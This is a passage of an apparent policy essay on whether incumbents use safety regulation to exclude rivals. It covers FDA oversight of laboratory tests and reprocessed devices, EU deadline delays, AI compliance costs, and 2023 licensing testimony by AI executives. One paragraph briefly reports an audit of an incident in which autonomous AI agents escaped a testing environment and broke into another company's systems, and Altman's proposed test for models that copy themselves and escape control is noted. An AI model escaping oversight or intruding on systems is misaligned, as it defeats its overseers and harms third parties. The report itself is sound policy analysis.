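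The final rule exempted most existing laboratory-developed tests (LDTs) from premarket review. Pink Sheet's *It's Official* described the exemption for LDTs already on the market as broader than expected, and the rule also exempted tests approved by New York. A laboratory that already offered a cancer test could generally keep selling it, while one developing a similar test would need the FDA's permission. AdvaMedDx supported the aim of keeping existing tests available. A kit maker mainly trying to remove its competitors would have opposed that aim, since the LDTs already in use were taking its sales. AdvaMedDx may have accepted the exemptions to get any rule at all, but its position is still hard to explain as a simple attempt to exclude competitors. AdvaMed (2024) called the rule a first step toward the wider reform in the VALID Act.

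Each side could cite evidence on accuracy. A 2018 study in JAMA Oncology compared thousands of results from laboratories that had tested standard samples for mutations in three cancer genes. LDTs and approved kits were both right more than 97 percent of the time. The Association for Molecular Pathology (2026) still cites the study in defense of laboratories. But it covered well-understood genes and laboratories that took part in regular checks, so it is weak evidence for the accuracy of a new test that relies on a secret algorithm. AdvaMedDx pointed instead to New York, where reviewers had found design flaws and inadequate data in tests that laboratories submitted.

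The American Clinical Laboratory Association (2024) and the testing company HealthTrackRX sued over the FDA's rule on laboratory-developed tests (LDTs), and the Association for Molecular Pathology sued with the pathologist Michael Laposata. The FDA projected that the rule would cost between about $13 billion and $79 billion over two decades. Gonzalez (2025) reported in *Federal District Court Vacates FDA's Laboratory Developed Tests Final Rule* that Judge Sean Jordan of a federal court in Texas struck down the whole rule on March 31, 2025. He ruled that laboratory testing is a professional service and that Congress had put it under CLIA. His decision was about the FDA's legal authority, so it did not settle whether LDTs are safe enough.

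The FDA did not appeal, and in September 2025 it restored the old text of its regulation. It still regulates some software and the test components that companies sell to laboratories. The FDA's enforcement has remained limited, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* (2026). In May 2026 Representative Neal Dunn of Florida introduced a bill stating that LDTs are not devices. The bill would expand CMS's role and keep requirements on validity and patient safety. CMS asked for public comments on its laboratory rules, and the physician Kaitlin Sundling warned in *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing* (2026) that a proposal to loosen them was expected next.

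### An incumbent asks for easier approval

On January 7, 2026, Ventana, Roche's tissue-testing company, petitioned the FDA to move tests for PD-L1 from class III to class II, a change that would help its competitors. PD-L1 is a protein that helps doctors decide which cancer patients should get immunotherapy. In November the agency proposed the same change for all tests of this kind that doctors use with approved cancer drugs. New competitors would then file a 510(k) instead of seeking premarket approval.

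Ventana and Dako, a brand owned by the American company Agilent, dominate the market. Each accounted for six of the 14 old approval files that the FDA used to support its proposal. Gayed suggests that approval had come to cost them more than it was worth as a barrier to competitors. Since 1998 the FDA has approved 22 of these tests and about 270 supplements, or about 12 per test. A company files a supplement to change an approved product. In class II, it can agree on a plan for changes with the FDA and then make them without a new submission.

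This is Gayed's inference, and Ventana may have had other reasons. The FDA had already said it intended to reclassify such tests, so opposing the change might have achieved little. The LDT ruling also made approval less useful as a barrier, because laboratories can use their own tests to stain tumor samples while kit makers must still file. When enforcement against a rival is no longer possible, a company can still try to reduce its own costs. The FDA had proposed a similar change for genetic cancer tests in November 2025, and AgencyIQ's *Industry comments on downclassifying cancer tests* reported broad industry support.

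The FDA bases its safety case on 48 adverse-event reports in 28 years and no recalls in the most serious category. These low numbers may miss some harm, since a doctor who gives a patient the wrong drug because of an inaccurate test may never discover the mistake.

### Reprocessed single-use devices

The campaign against reprocessed devices concerned products labeled for a single use, such as heart catheters, that hospitals sometimes clean, sterilize and reuse, or pay specialist companies to reprocess. A reprocessed device often costs about half as much as a new one, and the manufacturer loses a sale each time a device is reused. Manufacturers had obtained FDA clearance for their devices, while many reprocessors had not.

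In the late 1990s, manufacturers formed the Association of Disposable Device Manufacturers, which pressed the FDA and Congress to hold reprocessors to the same requirements as manufacturers. They argued that blood and tissue could remain in narrow tubes and joints, and that repeated cleaning could weaken materials. These dangers are plausible, but the manufacturer chooses whether to label a device for single use, and the FDA does not require it to prove that reuse would be unsafe. Hospitals therefore suspected that some labels had more to do with sales than with safety.

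The FDA announced in August 2000 that it would regulate reprocessors, including hospitals, as manufacturers. In 2002 Congress required additional data for some reprocessed devices to show that they were clean and still worked, and required labels to name the reprocessor.

The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 2000 that there was little evidence of harm from reused devices but that more oversight was warranted. In January 2008 the agency, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, reported on the FDA's review of 434 adverse-event reports from 2003 to 2006 that mentioned reprocessed devices. The FDA found only 65 in which such a device was or might have been involved. In those cases the device was one of several possible causes, and the problems resembled those reported for new devices. The GAO concluded that the available information did not indicate that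 reprocessed devices were riskier than new ones, but that it was too limited for a rigorous comparison.

The 2008 finding is evidence against any claim that cleared reprocessed devices are more dangerous than new ones. It does not prove that the manufacturers had been wrong to ask for regulation, because reprocessors had by then been working under the stricter rules for several years, and the rules may be why their devices performed well.

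The rules also failed to remove the competition. Many hospitals stopped reprocessing devices themselves, but specialist companies could afford the FDA's requirements because they spread the cost over many hospitals. Clearance probably helped these companies, since they could tell surgeons that the FDA had reviewed their products. Manufacturers then began buying the specialists. Stryker paid $525 million for Ascent Healthcare Solutions in 2009, and Johnson & Johnson bought SterilMed two years later.

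Once rivals have certificates, a manufacturer has to find other ways to hold them back. Biosense Webster, a Johnson & Johnson company, makes a system that maps the heart during surgery. It refused to provide staff to help operate the system when hospitals used certain catheters that other companies had reprocessed. In May 2025 a California jury awarded Innovative Health, a reprocessor, $147 million in antitrust damages, which the law triples.

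### The European Union's delay

The EU Medical Device Regulation is a clearer test of whether firms that comply early want a deadline enforced. In Europe, certification organizations called notified bodies, rather than a central agency like the FDA, assess most devices above the lowest risk class. The EU adopted stricter rules in 2017, after a French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone despite holding a valid certificate. They applied from May 2021, and devices already on the market needed new certificates by May 2024.

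There were too few notified bodies to do the work. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates, while almost 23,000 certificates issued under the old rules were still valid. Notified bodies estimated that they would have issued about 7,000 by the deadline, so hospitals risked losing products that nobody had found to be unsafe.

In January 2023 the European Commission proposed extending the certification deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices, such as pacemakers, and to the end of 2028 for others. The Commission's *Public health* (2023) said the safety requirements would stay the same and only manufacturers that had already taken steps toward certification would benefit. The Parliament and the Council approved the extension within about two months. Under the final law, manufacturers had to apply to a notified body by May 2024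 and sign an agreement with one by September 2024 to qualify.

The theory suggests that companies with new certificates should have objected strongly. If a company certified just before the original deadline lost 225 for each year of delay, like the pump maker, it would lose about 810 from the extension to the end of 2027 and about 1,035 from the extension to the end of 2028.

Most of the industry welcomed the delay. MedTech Dive reported that AdvaMed's chief executive, Scott Whitaker, called it a "strong step forward" for patients and asked for further help with the transition. There is little evidence of dissent. Craven (2023) reported in *Convergence* that Bassil Akra, a consultant, told a conference the extension "felt like a punishment" to some manufacturers that had been committed from the beginning. Akra was describing their disappointment, not a campaign to keep the deadline, and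 he also said the changes were positive.

Trade associations speak for their majority, so they may have hidden some disagreement. It is also likely that few companies had finished certifying all their products. A large manufacturer may sell hundreds of types of device, and one that had certified its hip implants might still be waiting for certificates for its surgical tools. The delay would hurt it on the implants and help it on the tools. Companies would also have been reluctant to publicly defend a deadline that threatened to leave hospitals without equipment. These explanations are plausible, but the objections the theory predicts were still rare or weak.

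The delay preserved one advantage for established companies, because it covered only devices that already had certificates or declarations under the old rules. Peter Bischoff-Everding, a Commission official, stressed at the conference that the EU had not postponed the regulation itself. A start-up with a new device still needed certification under the new rules before its first sale, and had to compete with established companies for the same notified bodies' time. Established companies could therefore support relief for their existing products without making entry easier for newcomers. It is disputed whether much innovation left Europe as a result. Richard Holborow of BSI, a notified body, told the conference that many such claims were "hearsay and not actual evidence".

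In December 2025 the Commission proposed a broader reform, which needed the approval of the Parliament and the Council. It would replace the five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews, simplify requirements for well-established devices, and reduce certification fees for very small companies. Ending automatic expiry would particularly help companies that already hold certificates, because they would no longer have to pay for full renewal. The lower fees would instead help new competitors.

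### When the first company pays more

The pump example assumed that every company pays the same price for a certificate. In *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Dora Stern found that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of device often bears a larger burden than those that follow. Among high-risk devices that went through the FDA's premarket approval process over three decades, the first of its kind spent 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer in review than later ones. She estimated that this delay costs more than 7 percent of the total expense of bringing such a device to market.

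Stern examined whether pioneering devices take longer to approve because their technology is unfamiliar or because the FDA has not yet decided what evidence to ask for. She found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but fell substantially once the FDA published clear guidelines. Part of the pioneer's delay therefore comes from finding out what the regulator wants, and its successors learn from the result. In earlier studies of drugs, by contrast, the first drugs for a disease got through review faster than later ones.

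Suppose the first pump maker must spend 1,200 on certification, and its experience reduces the cost for the second to 800. If both enter and share the market, each earns 900 before certification costs, so the pioneer loses 300 and the follower makes 100. Each would therefore rather wait for the other, and perhaps nobody gets certified. The pioneer can avoid this by committing to the larger output described earlier, which would keep the follower out and leave the pioneer a profit of 825.

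Without such a commitment, enforcement will not keep out a rival that can follow the pioneer through the process at a lower cost. For example, the FDA may use the data in an approval application once it is more than six years old, so the evidence that Ventana and Dako had paid for to get their cancer tissue tests approved helped the agency justify easier requirements for everyone.

Stern also found that small companies were less likely to be pioneers, which fits the idea that they struggle to finance a long and uncertain review. Publishing clear requirements early would help small companies most. It would also make entry cheaper for followers, so established companies may be less enthusiastic, although Stern did not study their lobbying.

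### Which patterns the theory explains

The theory best explains which companies device makers want regulated. Kit makers wanted the FDA to oversee laboratories, and original manufacturers wanted it to oversee reprocessors. In both cases, the companies asking for oversight had paid for clearance and their competitors had not. The auditors' findings on reprocessing and the mixed evidence on laboratory-developed tests also fit the earlier point that a company will ask for enforcement whether the danger is large or small.

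It explains less well how strict device makers want the rules to be. AdvaMedDx asked for easier approval for everyone, Ventana petitioned to lower a barrier to entering its own market, and European manufacturers welcomed a delay that reduced the value of early certification. The pump maker had one product and paid for one certificate, and then had no further costs. Device companies keep changing their products and adding new ones, so they are usually paying for a new approval while protecting the value of an earlier one. They have reason to want their competitors regulated too, but also to want compliance to be cheaper.

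## How large compliance costs are for AI developers

In the pump market, a certificate kept the rival out only if it cost more than the rival could earn. Whether AI rules cost enough to keep a company out depends on the kind of company. Frontier developers, which train the most capable models, spend so much on computing that compliance hardly changes their budgets. But a small firm that sells software for ranking job applicants may have to spend a third of a year's revenue to comply with the EU AI Act.

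### Frontier developers

The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted strict rules, published one of the few itemized estimates. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) covers the heaviest requirements then under discussion for general-purpose models. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, it assumed that five extra employees would test the model for a little over five months, at a cost of €644,000. Outside evaluators would cost €410,000, and documentation and a quality management system would cost another €360,000, for a total of about €1.4 million.

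The Future Society divided this cost by an investment of €1.99 billion and concluded that compliance would add 0.07 percent. But the investment includes the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for its next model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of one training run of this size at around $100 million. Compliance would add 1.4 percent to that, counting a euro as a dollar.

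The leading models now cost more than that to train. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI spent $490 million training Grok 4, released in 2025. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of training programs for the 2026 generation in the hundreds of millions of dollars and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027.

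The final training run is also a small part of what a developer spends. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research computing costs when they went public. The table shows the compliance estimate as a share of several of these sums, then repeats the calculation with a compliance cost ten times as high, in case the 2023 estimate is far too low.

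| Spending | Amount | Share if compliance costs $1.4 million | Share if it costs $14 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, research computing, one year to September 2025 | $141 million | 1.0% | 10% |
| Z.ai, research computing, one year to June 2025 | $216 million | 0.6% | 6% |
| Grok 4, final training run | $490 million | 0.3% | 3% |
| OpenAI, research computing, 2025 (projected) | $9 billion | 0.02% | 0.2% |
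| Anthropic, all computing, yearly rate in late 2026 | $40 billion | 0.004% | 0.04% |

Anthropic's figure, from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, includes the cost of serving customers. A company that releases several models a year would also pay for compliance several times. But Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). At that rate, it takes in $1.4 million in less than half an hour.

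The higher column is plausible because testing has become expensive. *AutoformBench* (2026), a test of advanced mathematics with 341 tasks, cost $125,606 to run on nine models, or about $14,000 per model. Running a hundred test suites of that size on one new model would cost a developer $1.4 million, before paying anyone to interpret the results. Safety tests may cost more or less than mathematics tests.

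Outside audits have so far been small. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation of an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved. An audit like that is cheap partly because its scope is narrow, so current spending is a poor guide to the cost of a thorough one.

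American state laws also look cheap for the companies they cover. Rinehart's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) used several language models to estimate how long a frontier developer would need to comply with the RAISE Act, a New York bill. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At $200 an hour, the first year would cost between $214,000 and $562,000. Rinehart opposed the bill, and the estimates are for an early version that required regular third-party audits. The final law defines large frontier developers as those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The highest first-year estimate is about 0.1 percent of that threshold.

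Official forecasts of compliance costs may be too low. California expected a rule on risk assessments to require 120 hours of work in the first year, while estimates from two language models ranged from 400 to 580 hours, according to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank. AEI calls existing cost estimates notoriously unreliable, but estimates from language models are weak evidence too. A company that spends $490 million on one training run would stay out of the market because of a $14 million compliance bill only if it expected almost no profit. That conclusion would hold even if the cost estimate were wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

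This could change if legislators keep the thresholds unchanged. The first known model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP appeared in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If cheaper computing cut the cost of such a training run to $10 million, the €1.4 million compliance cost would add 14 percent, which supports Ball's objection to thresholds that apply to models.

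### Small firms with high-risk products

The EU AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, policing and use inside regulated products such as medical devices. Developers of these systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data and provide for human oversight. They also need written procedures for design, testing and record-keeping, known as a quality management system, and staff to follow them.

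Published estimates of compliance costs range from €7,500 to €400,000, mainly because they count different things. According to *AIReg-Bench* (2025), the lowest covers only the assessment of one system, which can take up to two and a half days. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a European Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment, as The Future Society summarizes it, put documentation at €20,000 to €30,000 and a quality management system at roughly €330,000. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites academic estimates of up to €400,000, or up to 17 percent of the total cost of an AI system.

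The 17 percent figure comes from an example in a study for the European Commission, in which a system cost €170,000 to develop and about €29,000 to bring into compliance. The researchers later explained that the figure applied only to a company that wasn't already doing any of the required work. A bank or a maker of medical devices usually has a quality management system, so it would pay much less than a start-up.

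At the upper estimates, a firm with one product would pay €367,500 for the quality system, the documentation and the assessment, while a firm that already has a quality system would pay only €37,500 for the other two.

| Yearly revenue | Share of revenue without an existing quality system | Share with one |
|---|---|---|
| €1 million | 37% | 3.8% |
| €10 million | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| €1 billion | 0.04% | 0.004% |

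A firm with ten high-risk products could spread the cost of the quality system across them and pay about €70,500 per product. Established companies with many products and existing procedures therefore have the advantage that large firms have in Macedoni and Weinberger's model. The Act allows the smallest firms a simplified quality system, so the first row is close to a worst case. But a start-up that did face a cost of €367,500 would not launch a product that it expected to earn less than that.

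If compliance costs are near the upper estimates, small firms also have a reason to ignore the law. The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. A firm with €1 million in revenue therefore risks a fine of at most €30,000. The greater threat is that regulators can order its product off the market, which a competitor that had paid to comply would also want. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) expects many firms to take a middle way, following the letter of the Act while structuring their products to escape as much of it as possible.

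Rules on ordinary business software could reach far more firms. AEI reports that estimates from four language models put the cost of AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, at $2 million to $6 million per company over ten years. Many small companies could not afford even the low end, $200,000 a year. But the estimates varied widely, and the bill's definitions are so broad that it is hard to tell how many firms it would cover.

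AI may reduce the burden of complying with AI rules. *AIReg-Bench* tested whether ten language models could judge 120 excerpts of technical documentation against the EU AI Act, work that lawyers and consultants now do. The Institute for Law & AI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* suggests that legislators could write rules that take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work, which would reduce the advantage of larger firms. But automation is likely to help more with paperwork than with running tests or changing a product that fails them.

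### Barriers other than money

Delay can cost a developer more than evaluators' fees. The Future Society's estimate assumes more than five months of extra testing for the largest models, although some of that can overlap with development. MiniMax spent about $2.7 million a week on research computing, so one week in which that spending produced nothing would cost almost twice the €1.4 million. An incumbent can keep selling its previous model while it waits for permission to release the next, but a newcomer may have nothing to sell. A developer can also lose its technical lead while it waits. Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

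Regulators' discretion makes compliance costs harder to predict. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the code does not define the term. They distinguish three levels, from evaluators who can only send questions to a model and read its answers to evaluators who can inspect its internal workings and documentation. A developer cannot budget for an evaluation without knowing which level the regulator will expect. Large companies can hire people to discuss this with officials and can influence what they decide. Abiri argues that regulation can also reduce uncertainty, since clear rules are easier to plan around than unclear liability, though much of the supporting research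 concerns environmental rules.

Giving auditors access can also expose trade secrets and private data. Goyal and colleagues tested whether auditors could do without that access. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model each could see, how many questions it could ask and how much computing it had. More questions and computing helped more than deeper access when the auditors measured whether a classifier treated two groups differently, but seeing inside the model was decisive for detecting whether a developer had submitted a false answer. Regulators could therefore sometimes accept more testing in place of inside access, which would help developers that fear losing their secrets. The first two experiments used small classifiers, so the exact trade-off may differ for a frontier model.

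The early version of New York's RAISE Act set penalties at 5 to 15 percent of a model's computing cost, or $5 million to $15 million for a $100 million model. The state later capped them at $1 million per violation, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Liability probably weighs more on established companies, because a company with billions of dollars can lose far more in a lawsuit than a start-up, which can pay out only what it has. But business customers may avoid a supplier that could not compensate them, in which case liability protects established companies.

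When a developer releases a model openly, anyone can download its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run the model on their own computers. The developer can't update or withdraw those copies or monitor how people use them, and other people can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. A rule that requires a developer to be able to shut down every copy would therefore ban open release, however much the developer was willing to spend. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists recalls among the enforcement measures available to the EU from August 2026. A recall order could stop a developer from distributing an open model but could not recover the copies already downloaded.

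Such a rule would benefit companies that sell access to closed models, because free alternatives limit what they can charge. It could also be justified, because being unable to withdraw a dangerous model is a hazard. As with uncertified pumps, the incumbents would benefit equally whether or not the free models were dangerous.

### The EU's delay of its high-risk rules

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI delayed them to December 2, 2027 for standalone systems, such as hiring software, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The duties for standalone systems did not change, and rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI started on time (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). A European Parliament press release, *AI Act* (2026), described the amendments'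 aim as supporting companies while keeping the law's main provisions. Parliament approved the changes on June 16, 2026, and the Council gave final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

Much of the pressure for a delay came from large companies. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, called for a pause in the high-risk rules that September. The Commission proposed the delay in November, when the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were still unfinished.

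The most visible opposition came from consumer and digital-rights groups. BEUC, which represents European consumer organizations, criticized the Commission's wider package of digital reforms as deregulation that would mainly benefit large technology companies. Firms that had prepared early do not seem to have campaigned as visibly to keep the original date. They may have had little advantage to defend, because without finished standards few could have been sure that they complied. The study for the Commission estimated that maintaining a quality management system costs about €71,400 a year, so a firm that had set one up only for the Act would spend about €95,000 on it during the 16-month delay. That is a real loss for a small company, but probably less than a lobbying campaign in Brussels would cost.

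Certification bodies also had less at stake than when the EU extended its medical device deadlines. The makers of most standalone high-risk systems may assess their own products, so the delay postponed little certification work except for AI inside products that already need an outside assessment.

The delay may also help established firms because the Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers significantly change the design. Companies therefore have 16 more months to launch standalone systems that can avoid the rules, and a newcomer in 2028 will have to compete with those systems while paying the full cost of compliance. But many AI products change so often that the exemption may not last long.

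Critics also disagreed about whether the EU had done enough for business. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the excessive demands on high-risk systems remain. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from a research project, says the amendments also simplify obligations for smaller organizations. That relief would help competition more than a delay, because it permanently reduces the fixed cost for the firms least able to pay it.

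### What happened after the EU's privacy law

Economists have not yet had time to measure the AI Act's effect on competition. The closest precedent is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Like the AI Act, it requires companies of very different sizes to document their activities and assess the risks.

In a 2023 article in Management Science, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics services, that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15 percent for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 percent, and the relative shares of Google and Facebook grew. The overall changes had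 faded by the end of 2018, but they persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators had examined most closely.

Exit was much greater among mobile apps. Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019, and concluded in a 2022 paper that the law caused about a third of them to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many apps have almost no users, and some that left may have collected data carelessly, so the share of value lost may have been less than a third. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because it is hard to know in advance which would have succeeded.

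Profits followed a similar pattern. Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente estimated in 2022 that companies exposed to the law lost 8 percent of their profits on average. The loss was almost twice as large for small technology companies, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected.

These studies support the expectation that a uniform rule can harm small firms most, even if nobody designed it to. They are less useful for predicting the size of the effect in AI. Besides adding paperwork, the GDPR restricted the use of personal data, which many of these businesses depended on. Michal Gal and Oshrit Aviv argued in 2020 that it favored companies that collect data themselves over those that buy or share it. The GDPR also applied to nearly every company with European customers, whereas the AI Act's high-risk duties apply only to certain uses. The studies' estimates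 of market share, exit and profit do not include the value of better privacy.

### Models of safety rules and entry

Safety pressure can also make market entry easier if it falls mainly on incumbents. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models an incumbent and a newcomer that each train a simple statistical model on their own data. Each chooses how to divide its data between teaching performance and teaching safety, two goals that partly conflict. A company suffers reputational damage if its model is too unsafe, but the newcomer can be less safe before this happens because the public and regulators watch it less closely. The paper examines how much data the newcomer needs to outperform the incumbent.

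In the model, the newcomer needs less data than the incumbent because the incumbent must give up some performance for safety. A finite amount is enough even if the incumbent has unlimited data. If the companies differed only in the amount of data they had, the newcomer would have to match the incumbent. With values that Jagadeesan and colleagues take from research on language models, the newcomer's requirement at first grows in proportion to the incumbent's data. It then grows more slowly, with a sixteenfold increase in the incumbent's data requiring only an eightfold increase in the newcomer's, and eventually stops growing.

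The newcomer's advantage shrinks quickly if regulators hold both companies to similar standards. When the incumbent has unlimited data, halving the difference between the two safety standards multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about eight, or by about fifteen once the difference is small. An incumbent that asked legislators to extend its own obligations to small developers would be asking for a higher barrier to entry, though it could truthfully say that the newcomer was competing by being less safe. The model measures the barrier only in data, not in the cost of evaluations, computing and staff, so it cannot show whether an exemption for small developers would outweigh the other advantages of size.

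Legislators must also decide whether to regulate general-purpose developers or the companies that build products on their models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) found that a weak rule that applies only to the product companies can make products less safe. A simplified version of the paper's model shows why. A developer raises a model's safety from zero, and a product company raises it further. Each pays the square of the amount it adds. Customers pay 4 for each unit of final safety, and the two companies split the revenue equally.

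With no rule, each company adds 1 unit of safety, so the product reaches a safety level of 2 and each company earns 3. Now suppose the government requires the product company, but not the developer, to reach at least 1.6. The developer can do nothing and still collect its share, because its partner must reach 1.6. Safety falls to 1.6, the developer's profit rises to 3.2 and the product company's falls to 0.64. If the government instead requires the developer to reach 1.5 and the product company to reach 3, each adds 1.5 and earns 3.75. Both earn more than with no rule because each can rely on the other to contribute.

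In this model, a general-purpose developer has a commercial reason to say that governments should regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology. Laufer and colleagues find the backfiring effect in a wide range of cases, if the developer would invest something in safety without regulation and the product company would make a profit.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, does not find the effect. In Tsoy's model, one provider sells access to several competing companies, which bear the cost of accidents. They negotiate the provider's fee after it has invested in safety, so a provider that invests less can't charge as much. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on the split beforehand, so the developer can cut its effort without losing its share. Minimum standards never reduce total safety investment in Tsoy's model, whether they apply to the provider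 or to its customers, but a very strict standard reduces profits and can drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and similar customers, and considers everyday errors such as toxic answers or bad advice rather than catastrophes. The main analysis includes only one provider, so it can show when a rule would make an existing developer leave the market but not when a rule would keep a second developer from entering.

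## What AI companies said about licensing, 2023 to 2025

On May 16, 2023, a Senate subcommittee asked witnesses how the government should regulate AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted Congress to license the developers of the most powerful models. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, wanted rules for particular uses of AI, not for the underlying technology. Two years later, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

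### Companies that asked for licenses

According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the May hearing, Altman proposed an agency that would license AI development above a certain capability level and could revoke licenses. Before release, a model would have to pass specific tests, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and independent auditors would check the results. Altman said the amount of training computation would be the easiest threshold, but he preferred one based on what a model could do, such as help create new biological agents.

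At the hearing where he proposed licensing, Altman also asked senators to leave room for start-ups, open-source developers and independent researchers. He warned against a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry who testified beside him, agreed and called the danger regulatory capture, which is the main objection to licensing.

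No AI license existed, but OpenAI had already paid for much of the work that one might require. It had tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it, with help from outside experts. If an agency had required the same of everyone, OpenAI would have had little extra to do, while a competitor that tested for a few weeks would have had to delay its release. Microsoft shared OpenAI's interest in such a requirement because it had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, according to Fortune (2023), and used OpenAI's models in its own products.

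The theory still gives OpenAI only a weak reason to ask for licensing, because OpenAI would have needed a new license for each powerful model, and Google, Meta and Anthropic could all have afforded one too. In the pump market, the incumbent gains nothing from enforcement if its rival can pay for a certificate and stay. OpenAI might have gained by delaying its rivals or by deterring companies that had not yet raised the money to reach the frontier. It might have wanted to prevent an accident that would damage every developer's reputation, or Altman might have believed what he said about the risks. Marcus told the senators that Altman's fear looked sincere in person.

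Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a policy paper from the following week, endorsed Altman's proposal and extended it to data centers. Developers of highly capable models would have to notify the government before large training runs, assess the risks and let outside experts test the models. Operators of data centers that test or run these models would need their own licenses, with conditions on cybersecurity and physical security. They might also have to check who their customers were, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Microsoft thought existing laws were mostly enough for the applications that people use.

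Microsoft would have borne some of these costs, but it was unusually well placed to pay them. It had already built a supercomputer in Iowa with more than 10,000 advanced chips for OpenAI's exclusive use, and it could spread the cost of a data center license over more customers than a smaller cloud company could. It also sells many applications, which would have faced the lightest rules. Microsoft did say that developers should be able to get licenses for their own data centers. Its security argument is also reasonable, since stolen model weights are easy to move across borders, while inspectors can visit a data center.

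Microsoft's plan would have ended open release of the most capable models, because a developer could not let the public download models that were allowed to run only in licensed data centers. Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (September 2023) backed a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that included licensing by an independent oversight body.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for what amounts to a license in his testimony to the same subcommittee that July, though he did not use the word. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, recommended that the law require new models to pass safety tests during training and before release. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, oversee the tests. He said strict standards might cause a "substantial slowdown"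 in AI development, and that this might be necessary.

Amodei's main evidence was a six-month study that Anthropic conducted with biosecurity experts. It found that existing models could supply some of the specialized knowledge needed for a biological attack, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would be able to supply all of it within two or three years.

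Like OpenAI, Anthropic was asking for a rule that it already partly met. It had submitted its models to independent evaluators and was adopting the cybersecurity practices that Amodei wanted to make compulsory. But it was a small company that had launched Claude 2 only that month, and a long wait for approval would probably have hurt it more than OpenAI, which could have kept selling GPT-4. Self-interest better explains Amodei's request to keep advanced chips away from hostile countries, because chip restrictions raised costs for Chinese developers and not for Anthropic, though the request also had a clear security rationale.

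### Companies that objected

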